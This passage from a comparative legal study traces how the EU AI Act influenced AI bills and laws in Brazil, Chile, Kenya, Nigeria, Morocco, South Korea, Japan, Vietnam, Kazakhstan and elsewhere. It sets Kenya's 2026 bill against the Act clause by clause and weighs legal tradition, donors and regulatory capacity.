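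Sharing a language with Portugal had little effect on how Brazil worded its AI rules. The Portuguese version of the EU Act uses "risco elevado" where Brazilians write "alto risco". Brazil's category of "excessive" risk and the Senate text's "developers" and "appliers" are not translations of the EU's terms either. Brazilian drafters took ideas and structure from EU texts but often chose their own words, so a search for identical Portuguese sentences would understate what they borrowed.

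Spain used to be an important channel for European rules reaching Latin America, as with Uruguay's rule on automated decisions and Ecuador's competition law. But the EU's AI Act applies directly in Spain, so Spain has no full AI statute of its own to copy. The bill its government presented in March 2025 mainly sets penalties and names authorities. Latin American drafters who want the substantive rules have to consult the Spanish version of the AI Act, and they do not always use its vocabulary. The Act calls a deployer a "responsable del despliegue", while the Chilean bill uses "implementador".

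Official statements support the EU link but also name other sources. According to Semanario Local, a Chilean newspaper, the 2024 bill drew on EU rules, UNESCO and OECD principles, and the work of two congressional committees. *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), a set of slides used to present the bill to businesses, says that Chile should align itself with international standards, without singling out the EU. *Minuta Comite de Apoyo legislativo* (2025), the Cámara de Comercio de Santiago's minutes of a similar session, lists a supermarket group, a pharmacy chain and the post office among those attending. Companies like these are more likely to buy AI than to sell it in Europe, so they have little need for Chilean rules that match the EU's.

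Governments and regulators also had many chances to learn about European law. In March 2023, the EU and Latin American countries launched a digital alliance in Bogotá that includes discussions of AI policy. The network of Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking data protection regulators had published recommendations on AI in 2019. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part as observers when the Council of Europe negotiated its AI convention. These contacts made copying easy but do not show that it happened.

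Regional texts have had less visible effect. Some twenty countries signed a declaration on AI in Santiago in October 2023, but it contains principles rather than clauses that a drafter could copy. Copying between neighbours, which was common in company law, is also hard to find. Brazil's ban on autonomous weapons and Peru's ban on autonomous lethal capability have no equivalent in the EU Act, which suggests a link. But both countries could have acted on a shared policy, since Latin American and Caribbean governments had jointly called for a treaty on such weapons in Costa Rica in February 2023. Lincolao says that her text enshrines the freedom to innovate, and Congreso de Colombia (2025) lists "freedom of innovation" among the principles of another Colombian AI bill, but the phrase is too common to prove copying.

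### Does the EU model suit the region?

Lawyers in the region disagree about how well EU-style rules fit. Jose Luis Ambrosy, an officer of the International Bar Association's Latin American forum, told Deslandes that governments there were adopting a risk-based framework "inspired by Europe, with a focus on fundamental rights". His colleague Patricia Silberman said the region's data protection and cybersecurity rules were already closer to the EU's than to American ones. Digital Watch's *Latin American AI proposals draw on EU risk-based regulation* describes this as a fit with the region's "regulatory culture".

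If Silberman is right, Brazil finds the AI Act familiar because it had already adopted a data protection law along European lines, not because it has a civil law system. A common law country with a GDPR-style law, such as Kenya, should then find the AI Act familiar too. Diego Alvarez of the consultancy Niubox argued similarly at a 2025 conference of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He expected countries that had updated their data protection laws since the GDPR to have a basis for AI rules, and the others to struggle.

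The panel at that conference, which was held in Washington, nevertheless thought that EU-style AI regulation was unlikely to take root in Latin America. Its members gave three main reasons:

- Many people do not trust the state to supervise AI. The Chilean lawyer Javeria Sepulveda mentioned Mexico, where people face growing surveillance by the authorities.
- Regulators are still learning their trade, and heavy duties before they are ready could shut companies out of the market.
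- The EU can afford strict rules because companies want access to its large market. Mariano Peruzzotti, a lawyer at an Argentine firm, feared that similar rules in a smaller market would put investors off.

Sepulveda recommended taking principles such as risk classification and transparency from the EU Act and scaling them to local conditions, which is roughly what Peru did five months later. Andrea Saffie, another officer of the bar association, also worries about regulators with few resources and about small firms moving into the informal economy. She adds that EU countries start from harmonised laws, whereas Latin American countries differ in their data, consumer and competition rules. Latin American countries therefore lack a common starting point even though they share a legal family.

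Events since then mostly support the panel's forecast about statutes. Peru's regulation is in force, but Brazil's bill is stuck and Chile's government now opposes the country's EU-style bill. The bar association's experts were right about what drafters wrote, but if they expected congresses to enact it, the evidence for that is weaker. Silberman herself doubted in June that a deepfake bill would be among the new Chilean government's priorities.

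### American and industry pressure

The United States influenced Chile openly. *Ministra Lincolao y parlamentarios buscan argumentos en Washington* (Corvalán, 2026) reports that Lincolao and several Chilean legislators went to Washington in September 2026 to learn about standards and governance while her ministry was drafting the new text. But she had announced the change of direction weeks earlier, so the trip cannot have caused it. Kast's election is a better explanation. His government preferred lighter regulation and then looked for countries that offered it, including Singapore, which has common law and mostly voluntary AI rules. Contrary to Watson's theory of legal transplants, a politician's aims, rather than lawyers' training, determined which foreign law counted as an authority.

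In Brazil the pressure came mainly from companies and their allies in Congress. *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* (Leitão, 2026) describes a group of deputies who have helped to delay the AI bill and a bill on competition in digital markets. Leitão thinks the companies plan to postpone the vote as long as possible and then strip the text of substance, leaving the hard questions to later regulations. He is a columnist critical of the companies, and some of his evidence, including letters that industry associations handed out to deputies, concerns only the competition bill.

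The American pressure he describes also did not directly concern the AI bill. Twenty Republican members of the US Congress asked the White House to make a Brazilian bill, apparently the one on competition, a priority in trade talks. President Trump threatened 100% tariffs on countries that tax digital services. Both still gave deputies a reason to be careful with any rule that affects American technology companies.

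The elections, the unfinished report and the need for a deal with the Senate would have slowed the bill anyway. Ribeiro, the rapporteur, was campaigning in August, and PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) quotes him saying that Brazil could not miss its opportunity in the digital economy. Industry's effect is clearest in the removal of social media algorithms from the high-risk list in December 2024, the one change with a precise date. The Chamber can still amend the rest of the bill.

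## AI bills in Africa: former British, French and Portuguese colonies

Africa has both common law and civil law countries, so its AI bills can show whether the two groups copy differently. Latin America's bills cannot, because most of the region belongs to one legal family. Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana have common law, South Africa has a mixed system, and Morocco, Angola and most French-speaking states have civil law. Regulators in both groups have small budgets, and people there mostly use AI models that American and Chinese companies built.

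Few African governments have produced an AI bill. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) lists 13 countries that had a national AI strategy or a draft policy by July 2025. Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Ethiopia, Senegal and Tunisia have mainly civil law, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Zambia have common law, and Lesotho, Mauritius and Rwanda combine the two. Legal family is therefore a poor predictor of which countries wrote a strategy, though it could still matter for statutes.

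### Kenya's bill

Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator, published Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill on 19 February 2026. One of the bill's aims was to align the country with international standards, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* (Gichana, 2026) names the EU AI Act as one of those standards. *From AI Ethics Slogans to Auditable Systems* (2026), a commentary published by the broadcaster Capital FM, calls the bill "in part modelled" on the Act. The bill's clauses, which the law firm Oraro reproduces with comments, support that description.

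| Subject | EU AI Act | Kenyan bill |
|---|---|---|
| What AI does | Operates with "varying levels of autonomy" | Operates with "varying levels of autonomy and adaptiveness" |
| Provider | Markets a system "under its own name or trademark" | Markets a system "under their own name or trademark" |
| Deployer | Does not include "personal non-professional activity" | Does not include a "personal non-professional capacity" |
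| Technical duties | "Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" | "Robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity" |

The bill also contains the EU's phrases about placing a system on the market and putting it into service, so it has all four role markers. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not use the word "deployer" or mention adaptiveness, so Kenya's drafters must have worked from the final Act, a late draft or another text based on one of them.

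One clause in the bill may preserve wording from the 2021 proposal. It requires the "user" of an AI system to provide safeguards when an automated decision significantly affects somebody, but the bill defines a user as anyone who interacts with a system or is affected by it. Under that definition, a woman refused a loan by an AI system would have to provide safeguards for herself. The clause makes sense only if "user" means the lender, as it did in the 2021 proposal.

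The same clause describes human intervention, the chance to express a view and the right to contest the decision as safeguards in Kenya's Data Protection Act, but the Act's rule on automated decisions does not include them.

Other parts of the bill came from Kenyan law. The bill would create an independent AI Commissioner, but a clause on the Commissioner's budget allows reserve funds for matters that "the Data Commissioner may deem fit". The Data Commissioner heads Kenya's data protection authority, so the drafters evidently reused the provisions on that office without changing the title in this clause. They also copied the process for recruiting the Data Commissioner.

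The drafters of Kenya's bill also made mistakes of their own. Clause 35 covers offences, but its penalties apply to offences under section 34, which only requires public bodies to obey the law. Read literally, the bill sets no penalty for any offence. If a neighbouring country's bill repeated that error, its drafters would almost certainly have copied Kenya's.

### What the drafters left out

Kenya's bill uses the same four levels of risk as the EU's AI Act but not its lists of prohibited and high-risk uses. The bill prohibits "unacceptable risk" systems without naming any, and leaves the categories to regulations. For high-risk systems, it names seven sectors: health care, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. The EU act lists particular uses within each of its high-risk areas, which do not include agriculture.

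Suppose a start-up in Nakuru sells an app that recognises maize diseases in photographs. In the EU, the start-up would normally have no special duties. In Kenya, the regulations could class the app as high-risk because farmers use it. The start-up would have to assess the app's risks and its effects on human rights before launch, keep records for five years and send the Commissioner a yearly compliance report. If it skipped the risk assessment, it could be fined up to five million shillings (about $39,000), and the person responsible could go to prison for up to two years.

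Nyamu's bill has the Commissioner carry out "conformity audits", but it has no notified bodies, harmonised standards or equivalent of the CE mark. Like the Latin American drafters, Nyamu's drafters copied the parts of the EU Act that can be stated briefly and left out its product safety system.

Kenya's bill has no rules for general-purpose models. In *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a University of Nairobi briefing, Latif (2026) considers this the largest gap. A Kenyan bank that builds a credit-scoring program on an American model would have duties as a deployer, while the American company would have none. Latif adds that the bill's definitions and inspection powers are written for companies with a presence in Kenya.

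### Why it stalled

The technology committee of Kenya's Senate rejected the bill in October 2026. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reports that its members found the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry. Many Kenyan AI firms are start-ups that adapt open-source tools for farming, health care or lending, and they have little money for lawyers. The law firm Oraro had called the penalties reasonable and proportionate. Bowmans, another law firm, objected to a duty that would have applied to every AI system regardless of risk.

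The committee also wanted a national policy first, and by early December it had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill (Whitehead 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). The government began work on that policy in November 2025, three months before Nyamu published her bill. *Contextualising the AI Bill 2026 within Kenya's Evolving AI Governance Ecosystem*, a commentary from CIPIT at Strathmore University in Nairobi, had already questioned the order of events.

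Kenya may still pass an AI law. In July its Cabinet set up a standing committee on AI (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya's Cabinet forms AI committee, adopts outsourcing policy*). Ngugi (2026) reported in *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* that in the same month the government was also planning to deal with AI through a dedicated bill and a tighter cybercrime law.

Domestic events explain the timing of the bill better than any foreign influence. In 2025 Marianne Kitany, a member of the National Assembly, proposed a motion for an AI law, citing disinformation, bias and job losses. The news site iAfrica reports that on 6 February 2026 the High Court issued an order on a petition about the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI. It also describes concern about deepfakes before future elections. Nyamu's bill came out thirteen days after the order, too soon for the order to have prompted its drafting.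 But the bill's deepfake rules clearly address that concern by making it a crime to use someone's face or voice harmfully without consent, and they have no counterpart among the EU's penalties.

An earlier Kenyan proposal showed no obvious EU influence. In 2023, the Robotics Society of Kenya drafted a bill to create a professional society that would license work on robotics and AI, much as professional bodies license lawyers or engineers. Okolo and Raji report criticism that the bill was narrow and lacked effective enforcement. It did not progress.

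### Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa

Nigeria's House of Representatives combined four AI bills and passed them at second reading on 3 December 2024. One of the four, on controlling the use of AI, lists principles such as transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability. It requires risk assessment but does not sort systems by level of risk, so it has none of the stronger markers of EU influence.

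The Nigerian government has put more effort into a broader bill on the digital economy and e-governance. Officials have described its AI provisions as risk-based, with yearly impact assessments for high-risk systems and fines of up to ten million naira or 2% of a company's revenue in Nigeria. Nigeria's data protection law uses the same two figures, so the drafters probably took the fines from there, as Brazil's jurists did from Brazil's data protection law. Sorting systems by risk is closer to the EU Act, but it's also common in AI policy generally.

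THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026) reported in July that Nigeria's digital economy law was almost finished. It was evidently not in place by September, when allAfrica's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (2026) described the country's AI policies as still to come. The government had already launched an AI assistant for public services in May, built with Meta and a local company. Godwin Agaba Ochube argues in allAfrica's *Ambition Without Architecture* (2026) that Nigeria's data protection law leaves most algorithmic discrimination unregulated, although the country's deposit insurer has called biased algorithms a risk to financial stability.

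Ghana has an AI strategy but no AI statute. In 2025 its communications ministry consulted on an emerging technologies bill and on a data protection bill that kept its British structure.

South Africa's government has also used policy documents, publishing a framework in 2024 and a draft national policy in April 2026. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft within weeks because its reference list included articles that did not exist, probably invented by a chatbot. The list is therefore weak evidence of what the drafters read.

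### Morocco, Angola and French-speaking Africa

Morocco has French-style civil law, with Islamic law in family matters. A proposal to create a national AI agency became public in June 2026, when Hanaa Belkheir explained it in Chaker (2026), *Proposition de loi pour créer une Agence nationale de l’IA*. In French parliamentary terms, a *proposition de loi* comes from members of parliament rather than the government, so this was an individual initiative, like Nyamu's.

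In November Morocco's digital minister, Ahmed Rahhou, said that the country had begun to prepare an official framework for AI and warned against prohibition, according to Hespress' *المغرب يتجه نحو تقنين الذكاء الاصطناعي.. رحو يحذر من مخاطر المنع* (2026). A week later he said that Moroccan regulation would not impose obligations on global companies, according to Hespress' *المغرب يخطط لتقنين الذكاء الاصطناعي دون التزامات على الشركات العالمية* (2026). A law on these lines would omit the central feature of the EU Act, which puts its heaviest duties on the companies that develop AI, wherever they are based.

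The wording of Kenya's bill would have exempted foreign model developers, and Morocco's minister wants to exempt them on purpose. The two countries have different legal traditions but similar bargaining power. A company facing fines in either country can stop offering its model there at little cost, which it could not do in the EU.

Morocco also wants to update its 2009 data protection law for AI (El Khyat, 2026, *Morocco wants to update its data privacy laws for the AI era*). The revision could be a better test of legal tradition's influence than an AI law, because the 2009 law closely follows French law. If the revision repeats wording that France has added since 2018 and that is not in the GDPR, Moroccan drafters are still working from French statutes.

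Angola's government has been preparing an AI law since 2025 and can draw on UNESCO's assessment. French-speaking governments have mostly produced AI strategies. Benin and Senegal had theirs by 2025, and Côte d'Ivoire is including AI in its wider digital strategy. None of the three has a bill as detailed as Kenya's.

### Comparing the two groups

| Country | Legal tradition | Main text | Position in late 2026 | Signs of the EU Act |
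|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Common law | Senate bill of 2026 | Committee advised the Senate to drop it | Definitions, roles, four levels of risk |
| Nigeria | Common law | Combined House bills | Passed second reading in 2024 | None of the stronger ones |
| Nigeria | Common law | Digital economy bill | Promised "in weeks" in July | Sorting by risk |
| Ghana | Common law | National strategy | In use | No AI statute to compare |
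| South Africa | Mixed | Draft national policy | Withdrawn in April | No statute to compare |
| Morocco | Civil law | Government framework | In preparation | None, and an exemption for global companies |
| Angola | Civil law | Planned AI law | In preparation | No final text to compare |

It is unclear whether the two groups copied different rules, because only Kenya has a text detailed enough to compare line by line with the EU's. The groups differ little in form, since strategies are the most common type of document in both. No government in the table has adopted the British approach of giving every existing regulator a set of AI principles, although Nigeria's planned law would work partly through existing agencies.

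Kenya and Nigeria, both common law countries, had AI bills in parliament by 2023 or 2024, before Morocco or Angola. But Senegal and Morocco passed data protection laws years before Kenya and Nigeria. If legal tradition made a country quick to regulate technology, the same group should have led both times. Individual legislators are a more likely explanation for the early AI bills, since Nyamu and the sponsors of Nigeria's four House bills did not have to wait for a ministry to finish its policy.

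### European text in a common law parliament

Spamann's research on company law suggests that a Kenyan drafter would look to Britain or another common law country rather than continental Europe. Nyamu's bill contradicts that prediction by taking its definitions from the EU. It could not have copied them from a Commonwealth statute, because none of the larger members had enacted a general AI law. Canada's failed bill was in English, but it regulated the "person responsible" for a system instead of providers and deployers.

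Kenyan commentary on AI also draws on sources outside the common law, unlike the Kenyan company law treatises in Spamann's study. Latif compares the bill with the laws of the EU and South Korea, and recommends a public register of government AI systems modelled on Canadian rules. Gichana contrasts the bill with policy in the United States and Britain and points to Singapore's guidelines.

The bill is weaker evidence against his wider argument, because the EU Act is not a typical civil law text and Britain has never had an AI statute for Kenya to copy. Kenya's choice may therefore show only that drafters who have no model from their own legal family copy the most complete law available in a language they know.

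The Kenyan bill uses EU definitions, but its enforcement clauses follow Commonwealth legal habits. The EU Act relies on administrative fines, while the Kenyan bill creates nine criminal offences and makes company directors liable if they knew of an offence and failed to exercise due diligence. Commonwealth statutes often treat directors this way. Canada's bill also relied partly on criminal offences, but two bills are not enough to establish a pattern.

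How far the prediction fails also depends on whether the text becomes law, since a senator can put almost anything into a bill. The committee that rejected this bill wanted a Kenyan policy first and did not ask for a British model instead.

### Commonwealth members with other legal traditions

Rwanda has changed its legal tradition more deliberately than any other African country. It inherited civil law from Belgium, but after the 1994 genocide many exiles who had grown up in English-speaking Uganda returned, and the new government moved towards common law. It made the rulings of the highest courts binding on lower ones. Rwanda joined the Commonwealth in 2009 and in 2019 repealed all laws from before independence.

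Rwanda's approach to AI does not resemble any single Commonwealth country's. Its 2023 national AI policy sets priorities for skills, data and public services but creates no duties that a court could enforce against a company. The government wrote it with help from German aid officials, The Future Society (a non-profit that advises governments on AI) and a Kigali centre linked to the World Economic Forum. These partners are a better guide to the policy than either Rwanda's old legal tradition or its new one.

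Mozambique, Gabon and Togo are civil law members of the Commonwealth, and none of them appears to have enacted a general AI law. Mozambique still has Portuguese-style codes after three decades of membership. Gabon and Togo modelled their data protection laws on French law years before they joined. If the Commonwealth publishes a model AI law, these three will be the most interesting countries to watch, because only membership would lead their drafters to use it.

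Cameroon has both common law and civil law. Two of its ten regions, the Northwest and Southwest, were under British rule and use common law in many matters. National statutes, such as the data protection law of December 2024, apply in all ten regions, and an AI law would too.

Cameroon also shows that a legal transplant can be politically dangerous. In 2016 lawyers in the English-speaking regions went on strike, partly because the government had not translated OHADA's uniform business laws into English and had sent judges trained in civil law to their courts. The protests grew into an armed conflict that has killed thousands of people. The causes went far beyond commercial law, but an AI bill that reached those regions only in French would repeat one of the lawyers' original complaints.

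Commonwealth membership can still help countries bargain together. The Commonwealth's *AI governance through a Commonwealth lens* (2025) describes research by Nazam Laila at Chatham House, a London think tank, that uses Rwanda and Bangladesh as case studies. Both countries belong to the Commonwealth AI Consortium, which Laila sees as a way for small countries to gain bargaining power. She is studying their influence on global debates, which need not lead to similar laws at home.

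### Donors, UNESCO and the African Union

FAIR Forward, a programme run by the German development agency GIZ, has worked on AI with Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda. Germany is a leading civil law country, but all five belong to the Commonwealth and have English as an official language. The programme supported the AI strategies of Ghana and Rwanda, and The Future Society advised on both. Two countries with different legal histories could therefore end up with similar strategies because the same organisations helped them.

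Germany and Britain supported work on Kenya's 2025 AI strategy. Gichana notes that some Kenyan policy specialists thought the strategy was premature and influenced by the EU's approach to risk. The EU had earlier supported Kenya's data protection bill and later presented the result as a model, according to ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*. The EU also runs a digital investment package with Kenya that covers connectivity, skills and governance.

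These projects gave Kenyan officials plenty of contact with European ideas. But there is no sign that a donor paid for Nyamu's bill, and a government adviser would probably have recommended finishing the national policy first. Aid seems to have influenced strategies more directly than laws.

UNESCO uses one method to assess countries of every legal tradition, including Kenya, Angola, Morocco and Senegal in Africa. Its Kenyan report found gaps in the protection of human rights. CIPIT presents this finding alongside Kenya's 2024 scores on the Global Index on Responsible AI, which were 8.79 out of 100 overall and 6.03 for human rights. Nyamu's bill included a duty to assess effects on human rights, which would have addressed this criticism. However, the EU Act also requires such assessments from some deployers, so the duty may not have come from UNESCO.

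The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, adopted its own strategy in Accra in July 2024. It does not divide AI systems into high and low risk. Okolo and Raji describe four kinds of risk in it:

- environmental risks, such as electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres' use of water
- system-level risks, such as biased decisions and misuse of personal data
- structural risks, such as unemployment and unequal access to AI
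- risks to African values, such as misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge

The strategy shares some language with the EU Act, but a drafter could not turn its categories into duties as easily as the EU's. The EU's high-risk category comes with a list of requirements, while a developer who learns that a hiring program poses a structural risk still does not know what to do about it.

The AU's concerns still have parallels in Nyamu's bill. It would require providers to study possible job losses and help retrain workers, and the Commissioner to write guidelines on AI's energy use. The EU Act contains neither duty in that form. Kenya's own strategy also discusses job losses, so the drafters could have taken that idea from there instead.

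The African Union's AI strategy is not binding, and most member governments have not yet written an AI law. But both common law and civil law countries can use the strategy, and it is available in languages that include English, French and Portuguese. It is therefore one of the few African texts that could spread across the continent, rather than only among countries that had the same colonial ruler.

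### Do imported rules neglect local needs?

ITIF, an American think tank whose funders include large technology companies, calls the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism" because countries that trade with the EU adopt rules they had no part in writing. It argues that the rules raise costs, restrict data flows and protect Western companies, which can afford to comply. For example, it blames Kenya's data protection law for weakening a thriving technology industry. It recommends flexible rules and regional cooperation.

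The claim that the EU compelled Kenya to pass the law is weak. ITIF itself points out that the EU has not given Kenya an adequacy decision, so Kenya has not received the main reward that supposedly compelled it. Investors did not flee either, and Kenyan start-ups raised hundreds of millions of dollars a year after the law passed.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation also criticizes Kenya for borrowing from the GDPR when the African Union already had a data protection treaty, the Malabo Convention. But the treaty did not enter into force until 2023, four years after Kenya passed its data protection law. Its drafters had drawn heavily on earlier European law, so Kenya would have imported many European rules even if it had followed the treaty instead.

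African researchers Okolo and Raji argue that a few Western countries and companies dominate AI and the rules for it, and that other countries then receive frameworks that suit neither their economies nor their capacity to enforce them. They praise the AU strategy for starting from African problems, yet they count the lack of the EU's risk levels as a weakness in Nigeria's House bill. These positions can be consistent, since a country can apply a borrowed method to its own concerns. But they show how quickly the EU Act has become a standard that even its critics use to judge other bills.

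Kenya's Senate committee thought that the bill's requirements were too heavy for local firms. Latif thinks that foreign firms should face stricter requirements, and would add rules on general-purpose models, as the EU has, and a right to damages. She gives the example of a Nairobi resident who is refused a loan by a bank because its program gives her postal address a low score. Under the bill, the resident might get an explanation and could complain to the Commissioner, but she could not sue under it for her loss.

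CIPIT's simpler objection is that the bill barely covers how Kenyans use AI. Mobile lenders already use phone data and payment histories to decide in seconds who can borrow. The EU Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, while Nyamu's bill lists only "finance" and leaves the rest to later regulations. In this case, a closer copy of the EU text would have protected Kenyan borrowers better.

Gichana argues that Kenya should regulate more lightly, using existing bodies such as the central bank, and cites American practice as a lesson, though that would also be a foreign model. The United States can leave much to the market partly because it has powerful courts, state laws and regulators with large staffs. Kenya would not gain those institutions by following the United States in not having an AI statute.

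Capacity is the most serious problem. Nyamu's Commissioner would have had to assess AI systems across the economy, run testing schemes, keep a register, investigate complaints and teach the public about AI. Funding would have come mainly from parliament and donations, which Latif considers entirely inadequate. She also found no procedure for settling disputes between the Commissioner and the regulators of banking, insurance and telecommunications.

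A lighter law would not remove that problem, because a regulator without staff cannot enforce short rules either. Ghana's data protection authority had a British-style law and did little for a decade. A government with a small budget might do better to start with one use of AI that already affects many people, such as digital lending, and give the work to a regulator that already inspects those companies. Kenya's central bank has licensed digital lenders under rules it made in 2022, but Latif notes that those rules do not cover how the lenders' algorithms reach decisions.

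## AI laws in Asia

South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, Vietnam and Kazakhstan all passed general AI laws between December 2024 and December 2025, more than in any other region outside Europe. These laws differ widely, although all five places have civil law systems. Japan modelled its legal codes on French and German ones in the 1890s, and Taiwan and Korea received versions of them as Japanese colonies. Vietnam had French law and then borrowed from Soviet law, which also shaped Kazakhstan's.

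| Place | Passed / in force | Main duties on companies | Penalties | Signs of the EU Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | December 2024 / January 2026 | Notices, labels, safeguards for "high-impact" uses, safety measures for the largest models | Up to 30 million won, deferred | List of risky uses, training threshold |
| Japan | May 2025 / September 2025 | Cooperate with government policy | None | None |
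| Kazakhstan | November 2025 / January 2026 | Manage risks, keep documents, label AI content | About $130 to $1,700 | List of bans |
| Vietnam | December 2025 / March 2026 | Classify systems, have high-risk ones assessed | Left to decrees | Roles, conformity assessment |
| Taiwan | December 2025 / January 2026 | None directly | None | Plan to classify risks |

### South Korea

South Korea's parliament merged 19 bills into one act, according to IAPP. In an IAPP article, Andrew Eichen describes the act as following the EU's and Colorado's AI laws. It sets separate duties for transparency, the safety of the largest models, and high-impact uses. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system can fall under both the safety and high-impact duties.

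South Korea's drafters borrowed the EU's method more than its wording. CSET's English translation of the Korean law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten high-impact areas, including drinking water, nuclear safety, loans and the assessment of schoolchildren. Most overlap with the EU's high-risk uses, but the drafters defined eight of the ten by reference to existing Korean statutes. Energy supply, for instance, has the same meaning as in the Energy Act. This kind of adaptation makes a transplanted rule more likely to work.

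South Korea's training threshold probably draws on both EU and US rules. The decree sets it at 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold and the same figure as in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The act defines an AI system much as the OECD does and bans no uses outright.

Suppose a software firm in Seoul sells employers a program that ranks job applicants. Hiring is on the high-impact list in South Korea's AI Basic Act, so the firm must manage the program's risks, be able to explain its results and provide for human supervision. The employer has no such duties, because the act covers companies that develop AI or build services on it and treats a business that only uses the program as a customer. In the EU, the employer would be a deployer with duties of its own.

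Bizhankook, a Korean business news site, reports a dispute over when AI counts as high-impact. One reading covers AI only when no human takes part in the final decision, while the other covers it whenever an algorithm could infringe fundamental rights. The first reading would exempt a hiring program if a recruiter always makes the final choice. A firm unsure of its status can ask the science minister for a ruling.

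Enforcement of South Korea's AI act is light. The government will order a company to correct a breach before fining it, and the maximum fine is about $20,300, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. It has also put off fines until at least January 2027. When the act took effect, the government believed that no existing model anywhere met the criteria for the safety duties, though models released since then may meet them.

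ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) still finds the act too burdensome, arguing that its broad definitions cover ordinary tools and that it makes firms report on their procedures instead of showing good results. ITIF prefers the act's support for data and industrial clusters, but thinks favouring small firms could keep companies from growing large enough to compete abroad. A separate act now promotes AI in public administration.

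### The "basic act" in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

CSET's translator called the statute a "framework act", following official Korean guidelines, but notes that "basic act" is more literal. The Korean term, *gibonbeop*, comes from the same Chinese characters as the Japanese *kihonhō* and the Chinese *jibenfa*. A basic act declares national policy on a subject, sets up a high-level body and requires a plan. Ministries then supply the detail through other laws and decrees.

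Japan made basic acts common after the Second World War, and its neighbours adopted the form. Japan passed a basic act on science and technology in 1995, followed by Taiwan in 1999 and South Korea in 2001. An older shared legal tradition made the form easy to adopt, since lawyers in all three places recognise it at once.

Japan's AI law works like a basic act, though the term is not in its title. It puts an AI headquarters under the prime minister, requires a basic plan, and calls for companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials may investigate harmful uses and give advice, but they cannot fine anyone under the law. Wolters Kluwer's *Kazakhstan Adopts AI Law* describes Japan's approach as putting innovation first and relying on voluntary cooperation. If the Seoul firm sold its hiring program in Tokyo, the AI law would add almost nothing to its duties under Japanese employment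 and data protection law.

Taiwan's act sets out seven principles, creates a strategy committee under the premier and has the digital ministry write a framework for classifying risks. Other ministries are then to regulate AI in their own fields, so the hiring program would face new duties only once one of them acts. The government published its first draft in July 2024, before the South Korean or Japanese act existed, so neither can have been the original model. Taiwanese officials did read both later, and a survey by TIPO, Taiwan's intellectual property office, mentions them alongside EU and OECD texts and Singapore's framework for generative AI.

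South Korea's AI law has the usual features of a basic act. The OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists its master plan, national committee and support for research and start-ups. But South Korea also added duties and fines for companies, which Japan and Taiwan left out. The shared legal form therefore predicts how the three governments organise AI policy, but not how much they demand of companies.

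### Vietnam

Vietnam's law comes closest to the EU's system. It distinguishes providers from deployers, makes providers classify their systems before launch and requires a conformity assessment for high-risk ones. An earlier draft had the EU's four levels of risk, with "unacceptable" at the top. The final law has three, and forbids certain acts in a separate article. Its middle level covers systems that could mislead people who do not realise they are dealing with a machine, which the EU addresses through its transparency duties.

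The Seoul firm would have to classify its hiring program and, if the program counted as high-risk, have it assessed before selling it. Whether it counted would probably depend on the government's list of high-risk systems, because the law's general test is whether a system could seriously harm people's health, rights or lawful interests. The law leaves the size of fines to decrees. Systems already in use in health care, education and finance have until September 2027 to comply.

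Vietnamese lawyers have also studied other Asian laws. Pháp luật và Phát triển, a Vietnamese legal publication, explains South Korea's AI act in detail, including what its basic plan must contain. This is evidence of interest, not copying, and the roles and conformity assessments in Vietnam's law resemble the EU's more than South Korea's.

### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's AI law came into force on 18 January 2026. The law firm GRATA International wrote, in Legal 500's *Draft Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan “On Artificial Intelligence”*, that the draft was partly based on the EU AI Act. The law's bans are the best evidence of this. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) forbids systems that classify people over time by their social behaviour or by "known, assumed or predicted personal characteristics". The EU ban on social scoring uses almost the same phrase, with "inferred"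 instead of "assumed". The European Commission's 2021 proposal had only "known or predicted", so the Kazakh drafters must have used a later version of the EU Act.

Kazakhstan's parliament weakened the bans in its AI law before passing it. The draft had eight, including one on live biometric identification in public and one on building databases by untargeted scraping of facial images. The final law has seven. It drops the ban on live biometric identification and replaces the scraping ban with a general ban on unlawful processing of personal data, though *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026) reports that a rule against untargeted scraping now applies under data protection law. Kazakhstan also allows a system to read people's emotions if they consent. The EU ban on emotion recognition applies at work and in schools even with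 consent, because an employee may not feel free to refuse.

Kazakhstan's three risk levels resemble European ones, but owners classify a system by what would happen if it broke down or stopped. A system is high-risk if its failure could cause an emergency or serious damage to, for example, defence or the economy. If the Seoul firm's hiring program stopped working, recruiters would have to read applications themselves, so the program would probably count as minimal or medium risk. Yet it could reject women unfairly for years without breaking down. The law separately prohibits discrimination, but the classification doesn't draw attention to such a program. The test suits computer networks better, and under the law, owners must apply the country's existing rules for classifying information technology.

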